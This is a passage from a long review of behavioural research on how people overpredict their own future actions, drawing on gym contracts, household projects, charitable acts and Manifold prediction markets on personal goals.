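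Koepcke's trial was designed to separate these errors. Participants would not know whether their sentences would have 21, 28 or 35 characters. They would predict how likely each length was, how much work they would choose at each length, and how much they would choose on average. If someone correctly predicted her choices at every length but expected too many short sentences, her error would be about the conditions rather than her own behaviour. The registration, last updated in December 2022, contains no results.

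### Commitment contracts

Economists have often treated the wish to restrict one's own future choices as a sign of self-knowledge. Many gym members showed this wish when they were offered either a guaranteed $80 or $80 that depended on attendance. 64% chose the conditional payment when it required 8 visits in four weeks, and 32% did when it required 16.

But a person who understands her present bias has good reason to refuse, because she knows she may miss the target and lose the $80, especially when she can't foresee how busy she will be. Carrera and colleagues consider a single visit whose burden is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the burden outweighs the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody with a β̃ of 0.8 or more should want any contract of this kind. An overoptimistic member sees less risk, since she expects to reach the target anyway.

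Random mistakes also inflate the number of people who accept a contract. If only 5% of people want one and 10% of all choices are mistakes, 14% will choose it, made up of 4.5% who want it and 9.5% who choose it by mistake. Mistakes in how much people say they would pay for an incentive are less of a problem, because answers that are too high and too low tend to cancel out.

The members' choices fit these explanations better than the idea that members knew about their own present bias. Members who were more overoptimistic were more likely to accept a contract for frequent visits. The enhanced display made members more aware of their present bias but less likely to accept such a contract. Members who would pay more to change their behaviour were only slightly more likely to choose a contract. Random mistakes would also help explain why many members accepted both contracts for going often and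 contracts for going rarely.

The 12-visit contract led members who wanted and received it to make about 3.5 more visits in four weeks. But by the model's estimates, accepting it left them $18.69 worse off on average, after allowing for the health benefits, the effort and the payments they lost by missing the target. Paying every member $1.90 a visit would have raised average attendance as much as offering the contract did, with larger health benefits and less effort.

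## Household projects and leisure outings

Someone who plans to paint the living room seldom has a record of similar jobs to consult, whereas a gym member can look up how often she went last month. To test how well people predict such one-off projects, Poon and colleagues approached shoppers as they left a large hardware store and asked whether they had a home or gardening project planned for the coming month. Those who did estimated the percentage chance that they would complete it within 30 days and rated, from 1 to 10, their agreement that they very strongly intended to do so. A month later, the researchers asked them by phone or email whether they had finished.

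In a second study, the researchers telephoned a random sample of households in and around Waterloo, Ontario. They randomly assigned each respondent to name either a household project, such as a repair, or a leisure activity, such as a weekend away. It had to be something the respondent hoped to complete within three months, had not yet started or scheduled, and did not do routinely.

| | Shoppers | Telephone respondents |
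|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 30 days | 3 months |
| People with a known outcome | 130 of 211 | 266 of 314 |
| Average intention, out of 10 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average predicted chance | 92% | 67% |
| Share who finished | 75% | 31% |
| Actual ÷ predicted | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Correlation of prediction with outcome | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Two thirds of the shoppers said they were 100% certain to finish. Of the 87 such shoppers whom the researchers reached again, 13 had not finished. The other 43 had put their chances at about 76% on average, and 24 of them (56%) finished. Both groups were too optimistic, and because they gave percentages, Manski's objection to yes-or-no answers doesn't apply.

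The telephone respondents' error was much larger than the shoppers', at 36 percentage points compared with 17. The shoppers had already chosen a project and bought the supplies, while many of the telephone respondents may have had little more than a goal. But the studies also differed in the time allowed and the kinds of plan, so they can't show how much a first step helps.

Predictions for household projects and leisure activities were almost identical, at 67% and 66%. Present bias should make people overpredict chores but not treats, because the reward of a treat is immediate. Poon and colleagues don't give separate completion rates, but respondents were almost certainly too optimistic about leisure as well. Even if half of the 266 respondents had named a leisure activity, and all 82 completed plans had been leisure activities, only 62% of those activities would have taken place, still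 below the predicted 66%. Present bias may still have contributed, since a leisure activity such as a weekend away takes some tedious organising beforehand.

Older respondents' predictions were no better than younger people's, although they have had more time to notice how many of their projects go unfinished. Those aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 points, and younger people by 33.

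Many of the shoppers dropped out, but this can't explain the optimism. Even if all 81 shoppers with no known outcome had finished, the completion rate would have been 85%, compared with an average prediction of 91%. Under the same assumption, the completion rate in the telephone study would have been 41%, compared with a predicted 67%. The size of the shoppers' error is less certain, because their completion rate could have been as low as 46% if none of the missing shoppers finished.

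The researchers also had to rely on people's own reports of what they had done. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they had not finished, in which case the true error was larger. On the other hand, a room painted except for the skirting boards counted as unfinished.

These results don't establish the planning fallacy in its strict sense. The interviewers asked telephone respondents whether similar activities had usually taken longer than planned, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

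### Thinking about barriers

Poon and colleagues tested three explanations for the optimism. People may not think about *barriers*, circumstances that could prevent them from doing what they intend. They may think about barriers but underestimate their effect. Or they may judge the barriers well enough but rely too heavily on the strength of their current intentions.

Participants rated two kinds of barrier on ten-point scales: obstacles within the task, such as running out of paint, and competing demands from outside it, such as a tax return that takes up the weekend.

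If people neglect barriers, asking about them first should lower their predictions. The researchers randomly chose some participants to rate the barriers before predicting and others to rate them afterwards. Shoppers who rated the barriers first predicted 89% on average, and the others 92%. Telephone respondents who rated them first were slightly more optimistic, predicting 69% compared with 64%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The shopper results are compatible with a drop of as much as nine points, but the telephone results make a drop of more than about two points unlikely, and two points is very little compared with an error of 36 points.

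One reason may be that people were already taking barriers into account. Participants who expected more trouble predicted a lower chance of finishing than others whose intentions were equally strong.

To test whether people underestimate barriers, the researchers asked the telephone respondents three months later how much obstacles and competing demands had affected their plans. The ratings averaged 6.0 for obstacles and 6.5 for competing demands, only slightly higher than the 5.8 and 6.3 respondents had predicted. But each person's earlier and later ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.23 for obstacles and 0.35 for competing demands. Respondents were therefore about right on average, but had only a limited idea of how much their own plans would be affected.

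This comparison is a rather indirect test, because someone could give the same rating before and after and still not have lowered her prediction enough.

Poon and colleagues therefore also tested whether people had failed to use information in their barrier ratings. They built a statistical model that predicted who would finish from people's own percentages, then added the ratings. If people had given barriers too little weight, the ratings should have improved the model. The ratings on their own helped a little to predict who would finish, but adding them to the model made no reliable difference in either study.

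A model like this can only detect mistakes that vary from person to person. Suppose every respondent overlooked the same risk, such as guests arriving on a free weekend, and so overestimated their chances of finishing by 30 points. The barrier ratings would not help identify who would finish, and the model would not reveal the mistake. Poon and colleagues limit their conclusion to barriers that people can identify when asked, and accept that respondents probably failed to foresee many other influences. They also cite a 2010 study by Peetz, Buehler and Wilson in which drawing attention to obstacles did reduce optimism, so their result may not apply to every kind of prediction.

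### The weight of current intentions

Poon and colleagues prefer the third explanation, that people rely too heavily on their current intentions. It draws on Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 idea of "prediction by evaluation". People judge how strong the evidence is and make an equally strong prediction, without allowing for how unreliable that kind of evidence is. A woman who feels very determined to paint the living room therefore says she is very likely to do it, even if she would agree that determined people often fail to finish such jobs.

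If this is right, predictions should rise more steeply with intentions than behaviour does. The published averages and correlations for the telephone respondents allow a rough check. The slope of a best-fitting line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations. For predictions, the slope is 0.626 × 29.17/2.31, or 7.9 percentage points per point on the intention scale. For completion, it is 0.217 × 46/2.31, or 4.3 percentage points. The table shows the values given by the two lines.

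| Intention rating | Predicted chance | Share who finished | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 14% | 22 |
| 6 | 51% | 22% | 29 |
| 8 | 67% | 31% | 36 |
| 10 | 83% | 40% | 43 |

People with stronger intentions were more likely to finish, but also more overoptimistic. In their own analysis, Poon and colleagues likewise found that this error grew by 3.5 points with each additional point of intention, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

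The steeper slope does not account for the whole error, because people with fairly weak intentions were also too optimistic. Prediction by evaluation could explain this too. If people simply turn the strength of their intention into a percentage, they do not take into account that less than a third of such plans succeed. But people who thought carefully about their intentions without knowing the success rate might make a similar error.

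The evidence from the shoppers is weaker. Nearly 80% of those with known outcomes gave the maximum intention rating of 10, which left little variation to study. This group predicted a 97% chance of finishing on average, and 79% finished. The other shoppers predicted a 73% chance, and 63% finished. Those with the strongest intentions overestimated by more, 18 points compared with 10, but the difference could be due to chance.

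The researchers also added intention ratings to the model that predicted completion from people's percentages. If people had given their intentions too much weight relative to everything else they knew, adding the ratings should have corrected for this and made the model more accurate, but it did not reliably do so in either study. Intentions and predictions may have been too closely related to separate their effects in samples of this size, or the percentages may have been too extreme in general. The evidence that people overweight intentions in particular is therefore less clear than the difference in slopes suggests.

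Another possibility is that people treated the questions about intention and prediction as the same. Ratings of intention correlated with predictions at 0.81 among the shoppers and 0.65 among the telephone respondents, somewhat less than the 0.93 that Rhodes and Matheson found when both questions used similar wording and the same scale. Predictions were also more closely related to outcomes than intentions were (0.36 versus 0.22 for the shoppers, and 0.29 versus 0.22 for the telephone respondents, though the second difference could be chance). Participants therefore seem to have distinguished the questions to some extent. But some people may give high answers to any question of this sort, which would also make predictions rise steeply with intentions.

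In a third study, Poon and colleagues tried a stronger way of drawing attention to circumstances. They asked 266 students at the University of Waterloo to estimate their chance of giving blood by the end of the year, about eight months away. Some students first considered one list of specific things that might prevent them, such as forgetting about the clinic or being too busy, and another of things that might help, such as signing up in advance or going with friends. Others first considered only a general statement about each kind of influence. The rest made their predictions before considering either.

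The specific lists made students agree somewhat more strongly that something might prevent them from donating (an average of 5.4 out of 9, compared with 4.7 for the general statements). But the lists did not lower students' predictions or weaken the link between predictions and intentions. In every group, predictions rose by about 11 points for each point of intention.

This shows that people can acknowledge an influence without adjusting their predictions for it. However, the lists included helpful circumstances as well as barriers, so students had little reason to lower their estimates overall. A longer list should still have reminded them that much depended on things other than their intentions, but the ratings changed only modestly. The researchers did not check who gave blood, so the study can't show how wrong the predictions were.

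### Appeals and reminders

The theory behind these studies comes from a 2006 paper by Koehler and Poon. They proposed that people predict their behaviour by starting with the strength of their current intention, then adjust too little for how easily circumstances will let them carry it out. Their first study was also about blood donation. About two weeks before a campus clinic, students rated their intentions to donate and predicted whether they would. Only 20% donated, and the donation rate rose less steeply with the strength of intentions than the predictions did.

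The theory also implies that strengthening an intention should affect predictions more than behaviour, while making it easier to carry out should affect behaviour more than predictions. Koehler and Poon tested this by inviting students to take part in an online survey starting two weeks later. They told some students that their participation was crucial to another student's research and others that it was merely helpful. Some students would also receive an email reminder on the day the survey began.

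The stronger appeal made students report stronger intentions and predict a higher chance of taking part, but it had little effect on how many did. The reminder had little effect on predictions but a substantial effect on participation. When they made their predictions, the students already knew whether they would get a reminder, as Koehler explains in an article for The Conversation, but they did not take this into account.

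Suppose students predict an 80% chance that they will take part, whether or not they expect a reminder. If 70% of those who get a reminder take part, and 50% of those who don't, the prediction is 10 points too high with a reminder and 30 points too high without one. The reminder makes the prediction more accurate by raising participation.

The effect of the appeal has other possible explanations. A student who has just heard that someone's dissertation depends on her may be embarrassed to give a low figure, whatever she privately expects. Her enthusiasm may also be real but fade within two weeks. Neither possibility explains why students who knew they would get no reminder were about as confident as those who knew they would get one.

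### Forgetting and effort

A recent diary study suggests that forgetting explains only a small share of everyday failures to carry out intentions, though one interpretation of the reminder result is that people overlook the chance that they will forget. In *Why do we forget?* (Haas, Hering and colleagues, 2026), 102 distance-learning students in Switzerland listed two non-routine intentions each evening for the next day, then reported the following evening whether they had carried them out. They did not carry out 565 of their 1,823 intentions, or 31%.

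Participants said they had forgotten only about 10% of the 565 plans they didn't carry out. They attributed 34% to changed priorities or rescheduling, 17% to running out of time and 15% to being too tired or unmotivated. In other researchers' data on plans for the next three days, people had forgotten 14% of the plans they didn't carry out.

Forgetting probably matters more over longer periods. The students only had to remember their intentions for a day, and writing them down would have helped. They may also have misjudged their reasons, or preferred to say that their priorities had changed. But if these shares are roughly right, eliminating forgetting would have reduced the diary study's failure rate only from 31% to about 28%, assuming the students would have carried out everything they remembered.

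However, a reminder can also give people an occasion to act on something they haven't forgotten. For example, an email about an online survey may arrive when a student is already at her computer and has a few minutes free.

Tasoff and Letzler (2014), in *Everyone believes in redemption*, asked people how likely they were to redeem a mail-in form, and compared the effects of a deadline reminder and an easier redemption process. The predicted redemption rate was 49 percentage points higher than the actual rate. The reminder reduced this error by 8 points, which could have been chance, and the easier process reduced it by 26 points. Both changes raised redemption, but neither reliably changed people's predictions.

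These results suggest that effort was a larger problem than forgetting, at least for a task that combines a small chore with a later payment. Forgetting may still have mattered, because someone who gets a single reminder at a bad time may forget again.

Tasoff and Letzler also told some people how often an earlier group had redeemed the form. This outside view had no reliable effect on their expectations, much like the plain graph of past visits that Carrera and colleagues showed gym members. The error fell by 7 points, which could again have been due to chance.

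Tasoff and Letzler attribute this to people giving too little thought to the effort of redeeming the form when they predict. Naive present bias could produce the same result. The member in the earlier gym example expected to go whenever the cost was below $8, but went only when it was below $6. If something reduces the cost from $7 to $5, she will start going, but her prediction will not change because she already expected to go.

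In *Everyone Believes In Redemption*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment, Letzler and Tasoff (2012) report that people who were more confident of redeeming the form were also more overoptimistic. This resembles Poon and colleagues' result for people with stronger intentions, but it is weaker evidence for the theory. If predictions contain random errors, the highest ones will tend to be too high simply because they include more of the upward errors.

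People who underestimate the value of a reminder may also turn one down. In a series of experiments at the University of Waterloo, Wudarzewski (*Great Expectations*) found that reminders usually helped participants complete a later task. Participants would accept a free reminder but were unwilling to pay for one. When deciding whether to sign up for the task, they relied heavily on how desirable it seemed, which did not predict whether they completed it. They gave too little weight to how long they would have to wait, which did predict completion. They may have refused to pay partly because people can set their own reminders for free.

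Koehler and his colleagues White and John found something similar with a programme to help students save money while they worked away from campus. Students who reported their progress every two weeks were more likely to reach their savings goals than those who did not, although both groups had started out equally optimistic. When the researchers offered other students a subscription to the programme, the typical student would not pay more than a dollar, even though the average savings goal was about $5,000. According to *Students need help to save money, but don't always know it* (2010), a news report on the research, the same students thought the progress reports would help other people.

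## Social commitments and charitable acts

Students who saw no need for progress reports on their own savings still expected the reports to help other people. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning had earlier found a similar split in predictions of kindness. On average, people say they are more likely than their peers to behave decently, so they must think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning tested which was true by asking Cornell University students to predict their own and other students' behaviour, then comparing both predictions with what students did.

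### Daffodils, votes and donations

One study concerned a campus daffodil sale for the American Cancer Society. About 250 students made predictions roughly a month ahead, according to *science behind holier than thou* (2010), a news story about the research. In another study, students played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual betrayal.

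The table shows the results as Dunning (2013) reports them in *The paradox of knowing*. It also includes a study of voting in a US presidential election and one in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces.

| | Predicted for self | Predicted for peers | Actual | Error for self, in points | Error for peers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | 40 | 13 |
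| Cooperate in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% | 23 | 3 |
| Vote | 90% | 67% | 61% | 29 | 6 |
| Pick up the pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% | 40 | 22 |
| Pick up the pieces, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% | 67 | 27 |

Students were much too optimistic about themselves in every case. They were also too optimistic about their peers, though less so. Their predictions about others were fairly accurate in the game and the election, but they expected more than twice as many people in a group to help with the jigsaw as actually did. The observers in the computer tutorial study were too pessimistic, so people's predictions about others are not reliably accurate either.

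Epley and Dunning also asked students how much of a $5 participation fee they would give to charity. Students predicted that they would give about half and that others would give about $1.80. When students had the chance to donate, they gave an average of $1.53. Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) reports that they gave $19.89 in total and would have given $31.72, or $2.44 per student, if they had been as generous as predicted. The total and the average imply that only 13 students faced the real choice. With so few people, two or three students giving their whole fee instead of nothing would have closed the gap. The donation study is therefore weak evidence on its own, though it agrees with the others.

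Asking people to predict their behaviour can also change it. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Steven Sherman, about 48% of people predicted that they would agree to spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society if asked. When asked to collect, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not. The predicted rate was therefore 17 percentage points above the actual rate among people who had made predictions, and 44 points above the rate among the others. The daffodil study followed up the class that had made the predictions, so it may understate how far such predictions exceed what people do when they haven't been asked to predict.

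### Circumstances and character

Epley and Dunning argue that people misjudge themselves rather than the situation. The jigsaw study, which Dunning ran with Emily Balcetis, supports this best. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help when others are present, because each waits to see what the rest will do. Students predicted this effect on other people fairly well, expecting a group to reduce helping by 22 points when it actually reduced it by 27. But they thought a group would make no difference to their own helping.

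Another of Epley and Dunning's studies found the opposite mistake. Students chose between a difficult, time-consuming task and an easier one, leaving the other task to either another student or a ten-year-old girl. Many predicted that they would take the difficult task, especially to spare the girl. But most students who faced the real decision took the easier one, regardless of who would get the difficult one. Students thus overestimated the influence of the girl's age, although they probably underestimated the influence of a group of bystanders.

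Dunning calls the general tendency "misguided exceptionalism". People accept that temptation and social pressure limit what others do, but think their own behaviour results from their intentions and character. Koehler and Poon have a similar theory that people give too much weight to current intentions; Dunning adds that people do this mainly when predicting their own behaviour. In the savings research, for example, people expected the progress reports to make others 17% more likely to meet their goals but to make almost no difference to themselves. The reports made participants about 11% more likely to succeed.

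The same pattern appears in exam predictions. Students rely too heavily on the mark they are aiming for when predicting their own results, but use past marks to predict other people's. Dunning describes using past marks, a simple form of the outside view, as the better approach.

People may resist the outside view even when they know how others have behaved. In two further studies, Epley and Dunning found that people used information about a population's past behaviour more readily when predicting someone else's behaviour than when predicting their own. A student who learns that fewer than half of her class bought a daffodil last year may lower her estimate of the chance that her neighbour will buy one, but leave the estimate for herself at 83%.

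People might predict more kindness from themselves than from others for other reasons too. Promising a donation is easy, and a low answer might be embarrassing. The wording of the questions may also matter. In the jigsaw study, students gave a likelihood for themselves but a percentage for their peers, and a single person may seem more likely to behave well than a crowd. That difference can't explain the voting result, because each student in that study predicted whether one particular person would vote, after reading a few facts such as their interest in the election. The average prediction was still only 67%, compared with the 90% who said they would vote themselves.

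### How much people know about themselves

In one of the voting studies, people's own predictions were only slightly better than their peers' at separating those who would vote from those who wouldn't, even though people know a great deal about themselves that their peers don't. Self-predictions correlated at 0.51 with whether people voted, and predictions by peers who had read just five pieces of information correlated at 0.48. Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, likewise found that the two kinds of prediction correlated equally well with later outcomes, but that peers were less overoptimistic.

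Replacing people's own predictions with a peer's would therefore reduce the bias without making it much easier to tell who will act. Peers who know someone well can sometimes do better. Dunning cites a 1999 study by MacDonald and Ross in which students' roommates and parents predicted how long the students' romances would last more accurately than the students did. But people usually know more than their peers about their private doubts and anxieties, which may matter when predicting whether they will enjoy a party rather than whether they will go.

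The bias also seems to vary between cultures. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies, on sharing out a reward, donating money and avoiding rude behaviour. People from individualist cultures, which stress personal autonomy, overestimated how generously they would act. People from collectivist cultures, which stress social roles and obligations, were generally more accurate.

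In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later had the chance to give them. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' donations accurately. The result fits Dunning's account, since people who are used to thinking about social constraints should find it easier to notice the constraints on their own behaviour. But British and Spanish children at a school on a Spanish island may differ in other ways, such as how well they know the children they are giving to.

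Later research by Epley and Nadav Klein qualifies the idea that people think they are especially good. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes experiments in which people believed they were less evil than others, but not necessarily holier. People may therefore rate themselves above others most when failing to act would seem shameful, and less when acting would be unusually generous. This work does not overturn the comparisons with actual behaviour, because a difference between how people rate themselves and others doesn't show which rating is wrong.

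### Predictions for a university year

People like to think they would buy a daffodil or vote. They may also be too sure of their predictions when no answer is obviously admirable, as with many events in a student's year. Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross tested this in *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others* (1990). Early in the academic year, they asked students to predict events in their social and academic lives, such as whether they would drop a course, declare a major or choose to live off campus, and to say how confident they were in each answer.

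The psychologist David Myers summarises the results in his textbooks. On average, the students were 84% sure of their predictions about themselves, which implies an error rate of 16%, but they were wrong nearly twice as often.

| | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions about themselves | 84% | about 70% |
| Predictions they were certain of | 100% | about 85% |

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports a similar error, overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15%, across a larger set of more than 10,000 predictions that people made about themselves and others in this research and a companion paper.

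The students were especially overconfident when they predicted something that most students did not do. Suppose 10 in every 100 students drop a course. Of those 10, 6 predicted that they would, and so did 9 of the 90 who stayed. Only 6 of the 15 students who predicted dropping a course (40%) were right, compared with 81 of the 85 who predicted staying (95%). If everyone was 84% sure, the 15 were far too confident and the 85 were not confident enough. Both groups would have predicted better if they had considered how many students drop a course in a typical year.

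People can be overconfident in this way without being optimistic. A student who is certain that she won't join a club, and then joins one, has done more than she predicted. The daffodil study shows that people do less of something than they expect, whereas Vallone and colleagues' results show only that people's predictions about their own lives are wrong more often than they think. Some of these errors will cancel out in a total, such as the number of students who will move off campus.

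### More spare time next month

People may also misjudge the future when they accept invitations, even if they aren't trying to look good. Someone who is too busy to give a talk tomorrow may happily agree to give one in two months, then regret it when the day arrives. Gal Zauberman and John Lynch explain this in *Resource Slack and Propensity to Discount Delayed Investments of Time Versus Money* (2005). They define *slack* as the surplus of a resource that a person thinks will be available for a task without taking it from other things they need to do, and they claim that people generally expect to have more slack in the future than they have now.

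In one experiment, people compared how much spare time they had that day with how much they expected to have on the same day a month later, and did the same for spare money. They expected to have more of both in a month, with a larger increase in time than in money.

Zauberman and Lynch suggest that people find it harder to learn to predict how busy they will be than how much they will spend. Rent and food cost about the same each month, so this month's budget is a good guide to next month's. Demands on time change from day to day. Next month's calendar looks fairly empty because it doesn't yet include the sick child, the late meeting or the friend who needs help moving. Afterwards, each of these may look like an exception, even though something similar happens every month.

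Suppose a woman has about 5 spare hours a week, and attending a friend's play would take 4 of them. If the play is this week, she declines the invitation because she would have almost no time left for anything else. If it is next month, she accepts because she expects to have 10 spare hours that week, which would leave her with 6. When the week comes, she again has 5. She would have declined if she had known this, but her friend is now expecting her.

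People can make this mistake without being present-biased, and it would affect pleasant activities as well as chores. This could help explain why respondents in the telephone survey were probably too optimistic about both leisure outings and household projects.

People are sometimes right to expect more spare time in a month. A student asked the week before her exams will almost certainly be less busy a month later. But if people give the same answer in most months, and their spare time doesn't keep growing, their expectations must usually be too high. To measure the error directly, researchers would have to ask the same people a month later how much spare time they have.

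People who accept too many invitations may still keep them. The woman could cancel, but she could also go to the play and regret it, or skip the gym that evening to go. Cancelling would disappoint her friend, while nobody is waiting for her at the gym. People who overestimate their spare time might therefore cut back on exercise or household projects more than on social events. A study that measured only whether people kept their social commitments would miss this.

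### What happens to a week of plans

Very little research follows ordinary social plans, such as dinner with a friend, from the time people make them to the day itself. The leisure outings in the telephone survey come closest, but Poon and colleagues did not publish a separate completion rate for them. Most of Epley and Dunning's studies concern single acts of charity or fairness by students. None of this research gives a figure that an analyst could apply to people's plans for dinners and parties.

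Social plans also differ from solitary ones, so a figure for gym visits may not apply to them. A promise to another person is harder to break than a promise to oneself, which should make people more reliable. But a dinner for two falls through if either person can't come. If each has an independent 90% chance of being able to come, the dinner has an 81% chance of taking place. Someone who judges her own reliability correctly but forgets about her friend's will overestimate that chance by nine percentage points. A party for twenty can still go ahead if several guests cancel.

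Transport researchers have developed a method that could provide better evidence. They want to know how people decide on their daily activities, because most activities involve a trip and an ordinary travel diary shows only the trips people made. *A Computerized Household Activity Scheduling Survey* (2000) describes a program that Sean Doherty and Eric Miller tried out with households in Hamilton, Ontario. People entered whatever they had already planned for the coming week, then returned each day to add, change or delete activities until the calendar showed what they had done. The program recorded every change.

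These diaries show that people plan some activities well ahead, arrange others at short notice and do others on impulse, often in gaps between planned activities. The diaries cover work, shopping and childcare as well as social life, and they record plans rather than predictions. Having to fill in a calendar every day may also lead people to plan more than they otherwise would.

Even so, such a record lets us separate changes that a simple comparison of planned and actual totals would mix together. The invented figures below show how a week might turn out for a group that has planned 200 three-hour social outings.

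| | Outings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for this week | 200 | 600 |
| Cancelled | −50 | −150 |
| Moved to a later week | −20 | −60 |
| Moved here from an earlier week | +20 | +60 |
| Shortened | 0 | −40 |
| Unplanned outings added | +60 | +90 |
| What took place | 210 | 500 |

How reliable these people look depends on the measure. Only 130 of the 200 planned outings (65%) took place that week, but these people went out 210 times in total, slightly more often than planned, and spent 500 hours doing so, 17% less than planned. A restaurant that has taken bookings needs to know the share of planned outings that take place, a bus company needs something like the total number of outings, and a researcher studying how people use their time needs the total hours.

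If a couple postpone an outing from Friday to Sunday, it counts as a failure when the question is about Friday, but not when it is about the week. Most postponed outings eventually either take place or are cancelled, so a study of a single week may make people look less reliable than they are.

The unplanned outings matter most for totals. An analyst who reduced the 200 planned outings to 130, because people keep 65% of their plans, would be much further out than one who left the figure at 200. Ignoring unplanned activity was a small problem in the exercise surveys, where very few people were active without intending to be. It is probably a larger one for social life, because a friend can ring up and suggest a drink. Unplanned outings may also stop people from keeping their plans, since a drink that runs late can replace a planned dinner.

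Laboratory research by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth in 1979 suggests that unplanned events aren't the only reason schedules fail. As Buehler and colleagues describe it, people planned a sequence of errands in an imaginary town and typically overestimated how many they could fit into the time available, even after repeated feedback that they had planned too much. The imaginary town had no interruptions, such as a friend's call or a sick child, so these people had overfilled their schedules from the start.

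## Prediction markets on personal goals

Someone who distrusts her own forecast can ask other people for theirs, or invite them to bet on the outcome on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade on whether future events will happen. Any user can post a yes-or-no question, including one about their own life, such as "Will I go to the gym three times this week?" *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared prices with outcomes in 6,150 markets that 1,660 people had opened about themselves. The prices were too optimistic on average, even though traders gain by being right.

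### How a price becomes a forecast

Traders on Manifold use a play currency called mana to buy YES or NO shares. Each YES share pays 1 mana if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. Suppose a YES share in the gym question costs 0.60 mana and a NO share costs 0.40. Someone who thinks the woman has a 70% chance of going three times expects to gain 0.10 mana on each YES share, while someone who thinks she has a 50% chance expects to gain the same on each NO share. Buying YES shares raises the YES price and buying NO shares lowers it, so that price roughly reflects the balance of opinion. Manifold displays the price of 0.60 mana as a 60% chance.

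Most trades are with a program that sets the price by a formula, which *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains. The program holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and for a market that opens at 50% the price of YES is *n*/(*n* + *y*). When a trader spends some mana on YES, the program adds that many shares of each kind, then gives the trader enough YES shares to bring *y* × *n* back to its earlier value. With 100 shares of each kind, a trader who spends 20 mana gets 36.7 YES shares, leaving 83.3 YES and 120 NO, and the price rises from 50% to 59%. If the program held 1,000 of each, the same bet would raise the price by only one percentage point.

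Economists disagree somewhat about how closely such a price matches traders' average belief. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* shows that the two are close in many models. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, shows that the price may only narrow the average belief to a range centred on the price. If equal numbers of traders stake equal amounts on each side at a price of 50%, the YES buyers may put the probability anywhere from 50% to 100% and the NO buyers anywhere from 0% to 50%, so the average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

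Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing prices directly with outcomes. Manifold's prices generally match outcomes well. For example, Rasooly and Rozzi report that events priced at about 40% have happened about 40% of the time.

### Personal questions and outside events

Chen and colleagues searched for questions that began with phrases such as "Will I" or "Can I" and had drawn a bet from at least one other person. They compared these personal markets with two groups of markets on events outside the creator's life, such as elections and sports. The first group was a random sample of markets created by people who had never opened one about themselves, chosen to match the personal markets' timing. The second group contained up to five markets from each person who had opened a personal market. It was included because such people might attract unusual traders or write unusual questions.

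The final price is the last one before trading ended. The overestimates in the table were calculated before rounding.

| | Personal markets | Outside events, other creators | Outside events, same creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 6,150 | 6,272 | 4,486 |
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Share in which the answer was yes | 45.0% | 41.9% | 40.0% |
| Overestimate, in points | 4.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
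| Overestimate for final prices of 20–80% | 9.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

People did the predicted action 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. The error was larger when the outcome was still uncertain. At a final price of 50%, the answer was yes in about 39% of personal markets and 47% of outside markets made by other creators.

The overestimate was 3.5 points larger for personal markets than for other creators' outside markets, partly because fewer outside markets had uncertain final prices. The final price was between 20% and 80% in 17% of outside markets, compared with 37% of personal markets, and a price near 0% or 100% usually leaves little room for error. When Chen and colleagues compared markets at the same price level and adjusted for size, length and year, the difference fell to 2.2 points. It was 1.9 points when they compared personal and outside markets opened by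 the same person. The 2.2-point difference is the better measure of how far personal questions differ from others, but the 4.4-point figure is more useful for estimating from a set of final prices how many people will succeed.

*Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critique by a regular user, says the whole site leans towards YES. The outside markets do lean that way, but too little to explain the error in the personal ones.

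### How the error arose

Nearly all the markets opened at Manifold's default price of 50%, so the opening price was rarely anyone's forecast. In outside markets made by other creators, trading lowered the average price from 49.4% to 42.8%, close to the 41.9% that resolved yes. In personal markets, the average price barely moved, from 49.8% to 49.4%, although only 45.0% resolved yes.

The next table shows the error at different points in the life of the markets. The last two columns compare personal and outside markets at the same price, and a positive figure means the personal ones were more optimistic. The middle rows exclude markets that lasted less than a day or a week.

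| | Overestimate, personal | Overestimate, outside | Difference at same price | Difference where the creator never traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 4.8 | 7.6 | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| One day after opening | 9.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| One week before close | 6.9 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Final price | 4.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

When they opened, markets on personal goals were if anything less overpriced than markets on outside events. Within a day the personal markets were more overpriced, mainly because other people had lowered the prices of outside markets by an average of 4.5 points and those of personal markets by only 0.8. These averages exclude questions about things the person would not want.

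People also bought YES early on their own goals, which raised first-day prices by 2.9 points on average. But the error doesn't depend on their bets. Where they never traded, other traders raised the price by 0.7 points on the first day. In outside markets whose creators never traded, other traders lowered it by 4.3 points, although the answer was yes about equally often in the two groups (38% and 37%).

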